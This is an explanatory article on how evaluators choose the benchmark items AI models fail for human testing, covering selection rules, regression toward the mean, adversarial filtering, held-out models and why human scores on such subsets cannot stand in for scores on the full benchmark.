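# Testing people on the benchmark items that AI models often fail

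## What a human-feedback subset is and why it holds the items models fail

A human-feedback subset is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark that evaluators give to people, who answer the questions, rate them or comment on them. Evaluators often deliberately fill it with questions that AI models get wrong. The human responses help evaluators tell whether the models lack some ability, the question is faulty, or people get it wrong too. When people see only the questions that models fail, their score does not show how well they would do on the whole benchmark.

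### Benchmarks, items and scores

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators give AI models to measure some ability. Each question or task is called an item, though terms vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) prefers "test item" in its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and notes that others say "sample" or "example". Engineers who build AI agents tend to say "task".

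Most items come with an answer key, which is the answer the item's writers consider correct. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a letter, and a program can check whether the model chose it. Checking whether an agent has repaired software takes more than matching a letter, so evaluators need a grader. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. A grader may be a set of software tests, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a human expert.

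Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that people use this share to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions. A score on items chosen for their difficulty is not an estimate of either quantity.

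A bare accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. NAAIMES uses the example of a 10% score, which could be strong or poor, to explain why evaluators want a human baseline, a measured human score to compare the models with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets a demanding standard for one: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, response format and tools.

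### Why people see only part of a benchmark

Testing people requires obtaining ethics approval, recruiting and coordinating participants, and measuring what they do, while running a model on a few hundred more items takes little besides computing time. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) gives the expense of testing people as one reason why so much evaluation leaves them out.

Testing people costs more when the tasks are longer. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and organise information from the web, has 110 tasks that would each take a person about three hours. At $15 an hour, having one annotator do each task would cost $4,950 before platform fees, and the paper reports no controlled human baseline. For the 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts totalling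 2,529 hours, and the researchers still had to estimate the human time for 21 of the 169 tasks.

When the items need specialists, finding the people may be harder than finding the money. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) reports that experts earned about $100 an hour for writing and checking GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and that skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than half an hour on each question, even with web access. The 338 problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, take longer. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, estimates that a typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take several days.

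People also tire, so evaluators who want many answers usually divide the items among many participants. For *ARCH-B* (2026), each participant saw ten questions, and the researchers ran 583 sessions at $2 each to collect 16 to 18 responses per question. But each person is then scored on a different set of items, which complicates comparisons. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several, every language model annotated the whole dataset, while each human annotated only part of it. To check that the best human had beaten the models, the researchers rescored the models on that person's items alone. The models as a group did worse on those items than on the full dataset, so using their full-dataset scores would have made them look too strong in the comparison.

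### Measuring people or explaining failures

Someone therefore has to decide which items people see, and the right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

To estimate how well people do on the full benchmark, the evaluator needs a representative sample. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, five annotators each answered the same 300 randomly chosen questions. They got 1,279 of 1,500 answers right, or 85.27%. Choosing questions at random prevents biased selection, but a sample can still be easier or harder than the full benchmark by chance, especially if it is small. The human study for *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) used 40 random items, and two of the models scored higher on those items than on the full benchmark. The researchers simulated 100 more draws of 40 items and concluded that the sample was relatively easy for those two models, but within the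 normal variation for samples that small.

An evaluator who wants to find out why models fail needs items they failed, and a random sample may contain very few. *MMGist* (2026) reports the results of 12 vision-language models on 23,250 items from existing benchmarks. All 12 models failed the same 695 items, about 3%. A random sample of 40 items from that pool would include about one of these on average. To include 20, an evaluator would have to test people on about 670 randomly drawn items.

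Focusing on the items that models often fail takes much less work than reviewing a whole benchmark. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had results from 21 models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions. They shuffled the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Domain experts then voted to keep, revise or remove each question, without knowing which group it came from. The 20 failed questions form a hard subset, meaning a set of items that evaluators select because models often fail them. The other 20 are control items, which let evaluators compare the experts' verdicts on the two groups. Evaluators use different rules for how often models must fail an item before it qualifies for a hard subset.

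### What people can supply

Marking a person's answer right or wrong doesn't show why they missed a question, and a wrong answer may be a slip. After people scored poorly on causal reasoning questions, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) recruited 70 more participants, showed them again the questions they had first got wrong, and asked them to justify their choices in writing. An error that disappears on the second showing was probably noise, but one that recurs with a reason should count as a difficulty.

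Confidence ratings serve a similar purpose. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew 30 random items from each of nine benchmarks, most of them on social or moral judgment, and collected responses from 117 people. Participants rated each option on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of choosing one, then rated how sure they were on a second scale. The second rating distinguishes someone who firmly believes a remark is half supportive from someone who has no idea.

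It also shows where people disagree with the key. On one item, participants judged whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. The key was "unsupportive", but their average rating was 69.4 out of 100 towards supportive. Across the nine benchmarks, people agreed with the key on 69.7% of trials, and nobody had picked these items for difficulty. Such disagreement is reasonable evidence against the key when the item is a judgment of tone or morality. On a mathematics problem, it might only mean that the participants could not do the mathematics, so people's reasons and expertise matter as much as the number of disagreements.

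### Four outcomes, of which a hard subset records two

With a model's result on an item beside a person's, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passes** | Both succeed | Only the person fails |
| **Model fails** | Only the model fails | Both fail |

Items from the full benchmark can fall in any of the four cells, but items in a hard subset all fall in the bottom row, at least on the run the evaluator used to select them. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it may pass some of these items on a fresh run. Testing people only on the hard subset doesn't show how they would do on the items in the top row. Control items like those Ye and colleagues used provide a few observations there.

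The gap affects more than the human score. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes error consistency, a measure of whether two systems succeed and fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. Let *o* be the observed agreement, the share of items that both pass or both fail. If the model has accuracy *m* and people have accuracy *h*, and the two are independent, the agreement to expect by chance is

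*e* = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the model failed every item in a subset, its accuracy *m* is 0, and people agree with it only when they fail too. Observed and chance agreement are then both 1 − *h*, where *h* is people's accuracy, so kappa is 0 as long as people get at least one item right. For example, if people pass 60% of the items, observed and chance agreement are both 40%. Such a subset can contain many items that both people and the model fail and still give no evidence on whether their errors tend to coincide.

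"Person passes" also needs a definition when several people attempt an item. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition between teams of people on a small set of problems that Epoch AI calls non-representative. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved 22%, which is more than the average team but less than the teams combined. It solved no problem that every team failed, so the "only the person fails" cell is empty if one team's success counts as a pass.

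### Three readings of a failed item

Evaluators collect human responses to a failed item in order to choose between three explanations.

An *item defect* is a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a faulty grader that can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Anthropic describes a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks, in which a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check one particular place. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the grader marked it as a failure. A *shared failure* is an item that both models and people tend to get wrong. A *model-specific failure* is a sound item that people tend to get right but models tend to get wrong.

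A single cell of the table can fit more than one of these readings. An item in the "both fail" cell may be hard for everyone, or its key may be wrong and reject everybody's correct answer. An item that only the model fails suggests a model-specific failure, but the question may also be ambiguous, and people may have happened to read it as its writer intended. Pass and fail marks narrow the possibilities, but the evaluator also needs the comments and confidence ratings, and often has to recheck the key.

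Sources disagree about how common defects are among failed items. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is most often broken. *MMGist* checked the 695 items that all its models failed and verified defects in 27.8% of them, or about 193. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic is describing agent tasks with intricate graders and as many as 100 attempts at each, while *MMGist* covers questions about images. Still, *MMGist* has about 500 items that every model failed and in which the check found no defect. Human answers are needed to tell which of these people also fail and which only models fail.

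Statistics on the models' own answers are a poor substitute for human data. Test designers look for faulty items by measuring discrimination, the correlation across models between success on one item and the score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats a value near zero or below as a warning. But when every model fails an item, the results for that item don't vary, so its discrimination is undefined. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot with two story episodes and 70 model runs, has no human data for comparison, which leaves open whether the patterns in its results come from the items or from the models.

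The case for a hard subset therefore assumes that human responses to the items models fail are informative about the failures. This assumption can be tested, and it would be in doubt if experts found as many defects in the items that every model passes as in the ones that most models fail. A second claim is that the human score on the subset is a poor guide to human performance on the full benchmark, though the two scores could still be close if what is hard for models is not especially hard for people. When NIST used the results of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a part of GPQA, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Finding out which would require testing people on the items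 that models pass.

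## How the failed items are chosen, and what choosing them does to model scores

Before testing people on failed items, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure. A *selection rule* is the stated criterion for including an item in a subset, such as "at most one model in three answered correctly". *Screening models* are the models whose failures the rule counts. Evaluators who choose different rules or screening models can get very different hard subsets from the same benchmark, and scores on those subsets may not mean the same thing.

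### Items that at least one model fails

The most lenient rule selects every item that at least one screening model gets wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models that judge other models' answers. Each of its 2,092 items has a question and two answers, one with a planted error, and the judge has to pick the better answer. Seven models judged the items, and at least one of them picked the wrong answer on 245 (11.7%).

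An item in that subset may be one that all seven judges got wrong or one that only the weakest did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge, still got 89.7% of the subset right, while GPT-4o-mini got about 27%. These items are not especially hard for Sonnet, and most are in the subset because other judges got them wrong.

The rule also changed the mix of errors. Li and colleagues had planted four kinds of error in equal numbers, but fabricated facts account for 62% of the failed items and reversed logic for 6.5%. Within the subset, GPT-4o-mini was right on 12.5% of the fabricated-fact trials and GPT-4o on 40.5%, so a panel without those two judges would probably have produced a different mix. People tested on the 245 items would mostly be looking for fabricated facts.

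*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) also used any failure to select tasks, but only as a first pass. It has 6,232 tasks in which a model applies written rules to a case, for example to work out someone's federal tax or an airline's baggage fee. Three models (o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempted every task twice by writing a program in the logic language Prolog. The researchers flagged a task if any of the six attempts failed. Human reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous tasks, and the researchers kept some of the remainder as the hard set and returned the rest to the training pool. The 251-task hard set includes 80 of the 300 airline tasks but only 78 of the 5,314 on housing law.

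Each task in this hard set is one that a reviewer considered sound and that some model failed at least once in one particular format. Scores depend heavily on the format. On the hard airline tasks, o3 scored 90.8% when the prompt included worked examples of programs, 18.5% when it had to write a program without examples, and 37.8% when it answered directly. Models are also capable of solving every task in the set, because Dou and colleagues had a model write a reference program for each task and discarded the task if two attempts didn't produce a correct one.

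### Items that most or all models fail

A stricter rule sets a maximum for the share of models that may succeed. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinExam-10K*, collected 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of two sets of finance exams, the CFA and the FRM, and had 17 models answer each question once. Ten of the models ran on their providers' servers and seven on the researchers' own machines. To keep the larger group from dominating, the researchers gave each question the score

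*s* = ½ (share of the ten correct + share of the seven correct)

and labelled it hard if *s* was at most one third. That gave 1,437 hard questions, about 14% of the total.

Oddly, this weighting counts a question as hard if all seven local models fail it, even when six of the ten others answer it correctly. A simple average over the 17 models would have labelled 1,347 questions hard, and splitting the models into three equally weighted groups would have labelled 1,727. An evaluator who reports only that "most models failed" therefore omits a choice that can change the labels of hundreds of questions.

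The strictest version of the rule takes only the 188 items that every model fails. Failing these may not show that models lack an ability, because most of the items are missing material needed to answer them. Exam questions often share a table or a case description, and many lost theirs when the questions were separated. After fixing the difficulty labels, Lin and colleagues found that 1,065 of the 1,437 hard questions (74%) lacked material they needed, as did 141 of the 188 that every model failed (75%).

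Tightening the rule from one third to zero therefore barely changed the proportion of incomplete questions. But questions that models failed were much more likely to be incomplete. The researchers manually checked 30 questions from each difficulty level and found 17 incomplete ones among the hard questions and one among the easy ones.

This leaves 372 hard questions with their context intact. The best model scored 54.57% on them, and only three of the 17 models beat the 30.40% expected from guessing. The selection rule guarantees much of this low performance. A question entered the hard set only if the panel's weighted average on it was at most a third, so the panel's weighted average over the whole set can't be higher than a third either.

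The models' tendency to choose the same wrong answer is more informative. On 148 of these questions, every model that erred picked the same wrong option. That option may be a well-designed trap, or it may be the correct answer and the answer key may be wrong. Finance-trained reviewers had checked every key before the models ran and corrected 36, so a trap is more likely in most cases, but any one of the keys could still be wrong.

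Some evaluators set no threshold and take the lowest-scoring items, as Ye and colleagues did with their 20 bioengineering questions. This method always yields the number of items they want, so if the models are strong, the bottom 20 may include items that many models pass.

### Difficulty fixed before any model answers

An evaluator can use an existing difficulty label instead of screening models. The exams behind FinExam-10K supply one because candidates take the CFA's three levels and the FRM's two parts in order.

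These stages are a poor guide to what models fail. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.174 between exam stage and model difficulty. Lin and colleagues labelled 9.8% of CFA Level I questions hard, 25.5% of Level II and 19.9% of Level III, so Level II looks hardest. Questions that lost their context seem to explain much of this. Among the 372 hard questions that are complete, Level II's share is 0.73 times its share of the full benchmark, and Level III's is 1.93 times. With incomplete questions excluded, the last level of each exam supplies more than its share of the hard ones.

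A subset chosen by exam stage consists of questions that examiners consider advanced. Its main advantage is that no model's lucky or unlucky answers affect which questions are in it. But it may contain few model failures, in which case people's answers won't explain many of them.

A benchmark can also select items by their difficulty on one task and use them to test another. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, filtered questions from seven medical question sets by how hard they were to answer, then used them to build a test in which the model reads a step-by-step solution and marks the wrong steps. A question that is hard to answer can still have a solution whose planted error is easy to spot, so the filtering may hardly affect scores on the new test.

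### Why the same model does better the second time

A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of the failures that put items into a hard subset will have been bad luck. The model will do better on those items in a *fresh run*, a new set of answers not used for selection. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. A model has a 95% chance of passing each of 800 items and a 30% chance of passing each of the other 200. Its expected score is 760 + 60 = 820 items, or 82%.

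On a single run, the model will fail about 40 of the 800 easier items (5%) and 140 of the 200 harder ones (70%). The evaluator collects these 180 failures as the hard subset, so the model's score on the subset for that run is 0 by construction. On a fresh run, the same model should pass 95% of the 40 easier items and 30% of the 140 harder ones, which is 38 + 42 = 80 items, or 44% of the subset.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the model's probability of passing an item, and let *μ* and *σ*² be the mean and variance of *p* across the benchmark. An item enters the subset with probability 1 − *p*, and passes the fresh run with probability *p*. The expected accuracy on the fresh run is therefore the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*, which simplifies to

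fresh accuracy = *μ* − *σ*² / (1 − *μ*).

In the example, *μ* is 0.82 and *σ*² is 0.0676, which again gives 0.44. Real models fall somewhere between two extremes. If every item had the same pass probability, *σ*² would be zero and the model would score its usual 82% on the "hard" subset, because all its failures would have been due to chance. If the model always passed some items and always failed the rest, it would score 0 again.

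Scores on control items regress in the other direction. The model should score about 90% in a fresh run on the 820 items it passed in the first run. The gap between the two groups of items should therefore shrink from 100 points in the first run to about 46 in a fresh one.

Running the model several times before selecting items changes the result, and the direction of the change depends on the selection rule. The table applies four rules to the same imaginary model.

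| Rule | Items selected | Share from the easier 800 | Score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one run | 180 | 22% | 44% |
| Fails both of two runs | 100 | 2% | 31% |
| Fails all of eight runs | 12 | almost none | 30% |
| Fails at least one of six runs | 412 | 51% | 63% |

Requiring repeated failure excludes items the model failed through bad luck, but it leaves few items. Twelve items are enough for people to comment on, but too few for a precise score. Accepting any failure in several runs keeps more items but includes those failed through bad luck, and the model nearly always passes more than half of the items in the resulting subset. Dou and colleagues also made six attempts on each task, though they divided them among three models. With many runs, an evaluator can estimate how often the model passes each item, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks,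 did using 64 runs.

Setting a model to give its most likely answer every time doesn't solve the problem, because chance still affects its results through incidental details of the item, such as which answer comes first. Li and colleagues ran their judges at the setting that minimises randomness and selected items using one order of the two answers. They then scored the judges on both orders, which is a partial substitute for a fresh run.

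*ARCH-B* contains enough detail to show the effect in real data. Each question asks which photographs and drawings belong to the same building and has four options. The researchers generated 2,200 candidate questions, gave them to four screening models and considered only those that at most two models answered correctly. After manual review they kept 354. Of these, 33 had been answered correctly by none of the models, 77 by one and 244 by two. The four models therefore gave 77 + (2 × 244) = 565 correct answers to the final questions during screening, out of a possible 1,416.

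Three of the four screening models also appear on the benchmark's leaderboard, where GPT-4.1 scored 77.97%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.47% and Pixtral Large 32.77%. Together, these three gave 645 correct answers, more than all four gave during screening. Differences in prompts or image handling may explain some of the rise, but we would also expect a rise if many of the screening failures were due to chance. Reporting the screening results as the models' scores would have badly understated their performance on the benchmark.

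Selection and scoring therefore need separate runs, because reusing the selection run biases the comparison in favor of people. If people get 60% of the 180 items in the example right, they appear to lead the model by 60 points on the selection run, but by only 16 on a fresh run.

### A large test of filtering by model

A fresh run removes the effect of the model's bad luck, but not any bias towards the screening model's particular weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured that bias with 18 language models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

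The researchers filtered each dataset with AFLite, an algorithm that earlier researchers designed to remove easy items. It screens items with one model, called the *adversary*, as follows.

1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every item into a list of numbers that represents the item.
2. Draw a random portion of the training items and train a simple classifier to predict the correct label from those numbers. Repeat this 64 times with different portions.
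3. Have the classifiers predict the label of every evaluation item, and record the share that get it right.
4. Remove each evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers get right. Remove the most predictable training items too, up to a fixed number.
5. Repeat with the items that are left, until a round removes too few training items or the training set has shrunk to a target size.

The hard subset consists of the remaining items, whose labels simple classifiers can't reliably recover from the adversary's representation. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation items.

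Phang and colleagues repeated the filtering with each of the 18 models as adversary and tested all 18 on every resulting subset. They trained the tested models separately from the adversaries, so a low score couldn't simply be a recount of the errors used to select the items.

Filtering lowered nearly every model's score. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%. The results on SNLI were similar. Scores fell less on the two common-sense datasets, where most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest adversaries. The researchers suggest that these datasets were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers found fewer easy items to remove.

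Strong adversaries also scrambled the ranking of the models on MNLI and SNLI. Close scores explain some of this. When all 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few items either way can move a model several places, which also makes such a subset a poor way to tell which model is better. On the common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, though the exact order depended on the adversary.

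When a tested model shared its pretrained starting point with the adversary, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The weakest models were already at the bottom, so they couldn't fall. Bad luck can't explain these drops. The subset was harder for that model than for its competitors because its own weaknesses had determined which items were included. The experiment only compares models built from the same pretrained model, so it doesn't show how far the penalty extends to more loosely related models, such as successive models from one company.

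A smaller comparison in the same work supports the same conclusion. For ANLI, a dataset in the same format as MNLI, people wrote new items to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. On the items from those rounds, most other models scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. A score below chance is a warning sign, because a model that merely lacked the ability would score near chance.

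For human feedback, the most important finding is that people agreed less on the labels of the items that remained after filtering. Five people had labelled each MNLI evaluation item, and an item stayed in the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full set but 73.2% on the subset left by the strongest adversary. Since agreement on an item can't be lower than 60%, this 15.3-point fall is more than half of the largest possible. On SNLI, agreement fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Items removed in the first round had agreement of about 90%, whichever model did the filtering.

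Stronger adversaries left a larger share of items that people disagreed about. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and they argue that scoring them against a single majority label is inadequate. They suggest collecting more human labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how the labels are distributed. They add that combining several adversaries might make the penalty fairer, but it wouldn't help with the disputed labels, because every adversary tended to select those items.

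### Whether the difficulty carries over to other models

To claim that models in general fail these items, an evaluator needs to test *held-out models*, which took no part in selecting them. The results of such tests have been quite different across recent benchmarks.

*ARCH-B* groups its questions by how many of the four screening models answered them correctly and gives the average accuracy of the remaining models on each group. The table also shows the number of candidate questions in each group before the manual review.

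| Screening models correct | Candidates | Kept after review | Accuracy of held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 147 | 33 (22%) | 28.65% |
| One of four | 256 | 77 (30%) | 41.38% |
| Two of four | 610 | 244 (40%) | 59.02% |

Questions that no screening model answered correctly were also hard for models that had no part in choosing them, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because the benchmark excludes questions that three or four screening models answered correctly, the table doesn't show how much lower the held-out models score on the benchmark than they would have on all 2,200 candidates.

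Two researchers reviewed each question and rejected those with duplicate images, images of the wrong type or answers a person could not work out. The more screening models had failed a group of questions, the smaller the share that survived (middle column). The researchers also balanced the types of question at this stage, and they knew which group each question came from, so not every dropped question was defective. Still, the pattern fits the one in FinExam-10K, where the questions models failed were disproportionately broken.

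Lin and colleagues dealt with the problem differently. Before reporting a model's score on the hard questions, they recalculated the difficulty labels using only the other 16 models, so the model's own answers didn't affect which questions were chosen. The scores were still very low. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.29% on the full benchmark to 34.68% on the hard questions, and GPT-4o fell from 69.15% to 15.42%. Leaving out one model hardly changes the difficulty scores, which have a correlation of at least 0.983 with those from the full panel. However, the method keeps related models in the panel, so several other OpenAI models still help determine which questions GPT-5.6-Sol is scored on.

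The results for Li and colleagues' judges are more mixed. The researchers had used seven judges' errors to select the 245 failed items, then scored the same judges on them, so they built a second hard set without looking at any judge's errors. They sampled about 288 ordinary items and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to make them harder by adding a minor flaw to the good answer and one or two true statements to the bad one. It succeeded with 139 of them.

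The judges' scores were much closer together on the purpose-built set, ranging from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 27% and 89.7% on the failed items. Some of this difference comes from the different way of making items difficult. But selection also widened the gap on the failed items, because judges that made many errors contributed many of their own failures to that set, while the best judge contributed few.

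On the failed items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 11.3 points worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at noticing that an answer had left out an essential condition, but on the purpose-built set it was 3.4 points better, with only 30 relevant items and wide margins of error. The broader claim that a judge's overall accuracy doesn't predict how well it notices omissions still held on the purpose-built set. The two judges that did best on omissions, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, were among the three weakest overall. With seven judges that is suggestive at most, but it doesn't depend on items chosen because the judges got them wrong.

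These results differ because the screening and held-out models share different things in each case. The formula for a fresh run extends to a second model. If the held-out model's average accuracy on the full benchmark is *ν*, its pass probability on each item is *q*, and each model's luck is independent of the other's, then its expected accuracy on the items that the screening model failed is

*ν* − cov(*p*, *q*) / (1 − *μ*),

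where cov(*p*, *q*) is the covariance between the two models' pass probabilities, which is large when they find the same items hard. Take a second model that also passes 800 items at 95% and 200 at 30%. If its 200 harder items are the same as the screening model's, it scores 44% on the subset. If half of them are the same, it scores 68%. If the overlap is only the 40 items expected by chance, it scores 82%, and the subset is no harder for it than the rest of the benchmark.

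The size of that overlap depends partly on how similar the models are. The models in the AFLite experiment were broadly similar in design and learned each task from the same training data, so it isn't surprising that the items one model failed tended to be hard for the others too. The models tested on *ARCH-B* vary more, and some are newer and stronger than any of the four used for screening. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.90% of the questions right, although at most two of the four screening models had answered each one correctly. The overlap also depends on how many models have to fail an item for it to be selected. A failure shared by all seven judges in a panel is evidence about judges in general, while a failure by one of the seven may reflect only that judge.

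Faulty items also increase the overlap, which makes high carry-over ambiguous. Every model will struggle with a question that is missing its table, and models that know the right answer will be marked wrong if the key is wrong. The housing-law tasks in *DEONTICBENCH* are an example of this ambiguity. When eight models directly answered the 78 hard yes-or-no questions, they scored between 17.4 and 32.1 on macro-F1, an average of how well a model identifies the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. Flipping a coin would score about 50 if the answers were evenly split, and about 33 even if they were all the same. Five of the eight models were not used in the screening.

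The difficulty of these tasks carried over almost perfectly, but lack of ability alone seems unlikely to put every model below chance. Either the models share a misreading of the statutes or some of the answer keys are wrong. Dou and colleagues had people review the tasks and remove the doubtful ones, which makes a shared misreading more likely. People who know housing law could settle the question by answering the tasks without seeing the keys. Testing more held-out models would not settle it, because they would probably give the same answers under either explanation.

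## Why the subset cannot give human performance on the full benchmark

An evaluator can get a model's score on the full benchmark by running the model on every item. People have usually answered only the hard subset, so the evaluator has to infer how they would do on the remaining items, and their answers to the hard ones provide very little evidence about that.

### The range that the untested items leave open

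Let *f* be the hard subset's share of the benchmark, *H_hard* people's accuracy on the hard subset, and *H_rest* their accuracy on all the other items. Their accuracy on the full benchmark, *H*, is the weighted average

*H* = *f* · *H_hard* + (1 − *f*) · *H_rest*.

If nobody has tested people on the other items, *H_rest* could be anything from 0 to 1. *H* could therefore be anywhere from *f* · *H_hard*, if people would fail all the other items, to *f* · *H_hard* + (1 − *f*), if they would pass them all.

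Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the evaluator selects the 150 that models fail most often, and people get 50% of those right. Then *f* is 0.15, and the hard items contribute 7.5 points to *H*. The other 850 items could contribute anything from 0 to 85 points, so *H* lies between 7.5% and 92.5%.

Econometricians call a quantity like this *partially identified*, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines to mean that more than one value is compatible with the observed data. The width of the range of possible values equals the share of items that people haven't answered. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the same result for surveys with missing answers, and shows that no narrower range is valid without extra information or assumptions. If people answered only the 1,437 hard questions in FinExam-10K,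 the range for the full benchmark would be 86 percentage points wide. If they answered only the 695 items that every model failed in *MMGist*, it would be 97 points wide.

An evaluator who wants a narrower range needs a reason to rule out the extremes, and people's answers to the hard items don't provide one. The width of the range does limit its usefulness, since people are unlikely to fail all 850 items that models tend to pass. The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 and, according to the textbook, abandoned them because they were often so conservative.

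### Why more participants barely narrow it

Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate of *H_hard*. If five people answer each of the 150 items and their answers are independent, the standard error of *H_hard* is about 1.8 points. With 500 people per item, it falls to about 0.2 points.

Testing more people per item hardly narrows the range for *H*, because the hard items are only 15% of the benchmark. Allowing for a 95% margin of error on *H_hard*, the range is about 86 points wide with five people per item and 85 with 500. Those 85 points reflect an identification problem, which remains however large the sample gets. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes such problems from statistical imprecision, which larger samples reduce.

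If the evaluator treats *H_hard* as an estimate of *H*, a larger sample can make the result more misleading, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number without reducing the error. Suppose the true value of *H* is 84%. The estimate of 50% is then 34 points too low, which is about 19 standard errors with five people per item and about 190 with 500.

Pollsters face a similar problem, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng named the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, shows that when the people who respond differ from those who don't, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an example in which answers from 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of the electorate, estimated Donald Trump's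 share of the vote no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 people who all respond truthfully would.

### Which way the bias runs

The error from using *H_hard* in place of *H* has an exact formula. For each item, let *S* be 1 if it is in the hard subset and 0 if it isn't, and let *h* be people's accuracy on it. Across the whole benchmark, the average of *S* is *f* and the average of *h* is *H*. The average of *S* · *h* is *f* · *H_hard*, because items outside the subset contribute nothing. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

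Cov(*S*, *h*) = *f* · *H_hard* − *f* · *H*.

Dividing by *f* gives

*H_hard* − *H* = Cov(*S*, *h*) / *f*.

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) uses the same identity to describe the error from large datasets that aren't random samples.

A weak relationship between selection and human accuracy is enough to cause a sizeable error. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) presents a version of the identity, due to Meng, that replaces the covariance with a correlation. In the terms used here, it is

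*H_hard* − *H* = *ρ* · √((1 − *f*) / *f*) · *σ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between *S* and *h*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of human accuracy across items. When *f* is 0.15, the square root is about 2.4. If *σ* is 25 points, a correlation of only −0.1 makes the score on the subset 6 points lower than the score on the full benchmark.

People's score on the subset underestimates their score on the full benchmark when the items that models fail tend to be harder for people too. This is probably the most common case, partly because defective items lower the scores of both people and models.

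The bias is zero if the models' failures are unrelated to what people find hard, and upward if models tend to fail items that people find easier than the rest. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on fine-grained handling of text. One task was to reorder a list of words so that none stays next to its original neighbours. Nearly all the models scored close to zero on it, and the best got 31.60%. People averaged 89.24% across the whole benchmark. If a benchmark mixed puzzles like these with specialist science questions that models answer well and most people can't, the hard subset would consist mainly of the puzzles, and people would do better on it than on the full benchmark.

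People and models can be weak at different tasks within one benchmark. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 language models with high-school students, PhD students and engineers on tasks grouped under four kinds of awareness. The weakest group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition, which covers monitoring one's own thinking, but the median model beat the best group of people by 26.9% on social awareness. Selecting the items that models failed most often could easily produce a mix of tasks that favours people.

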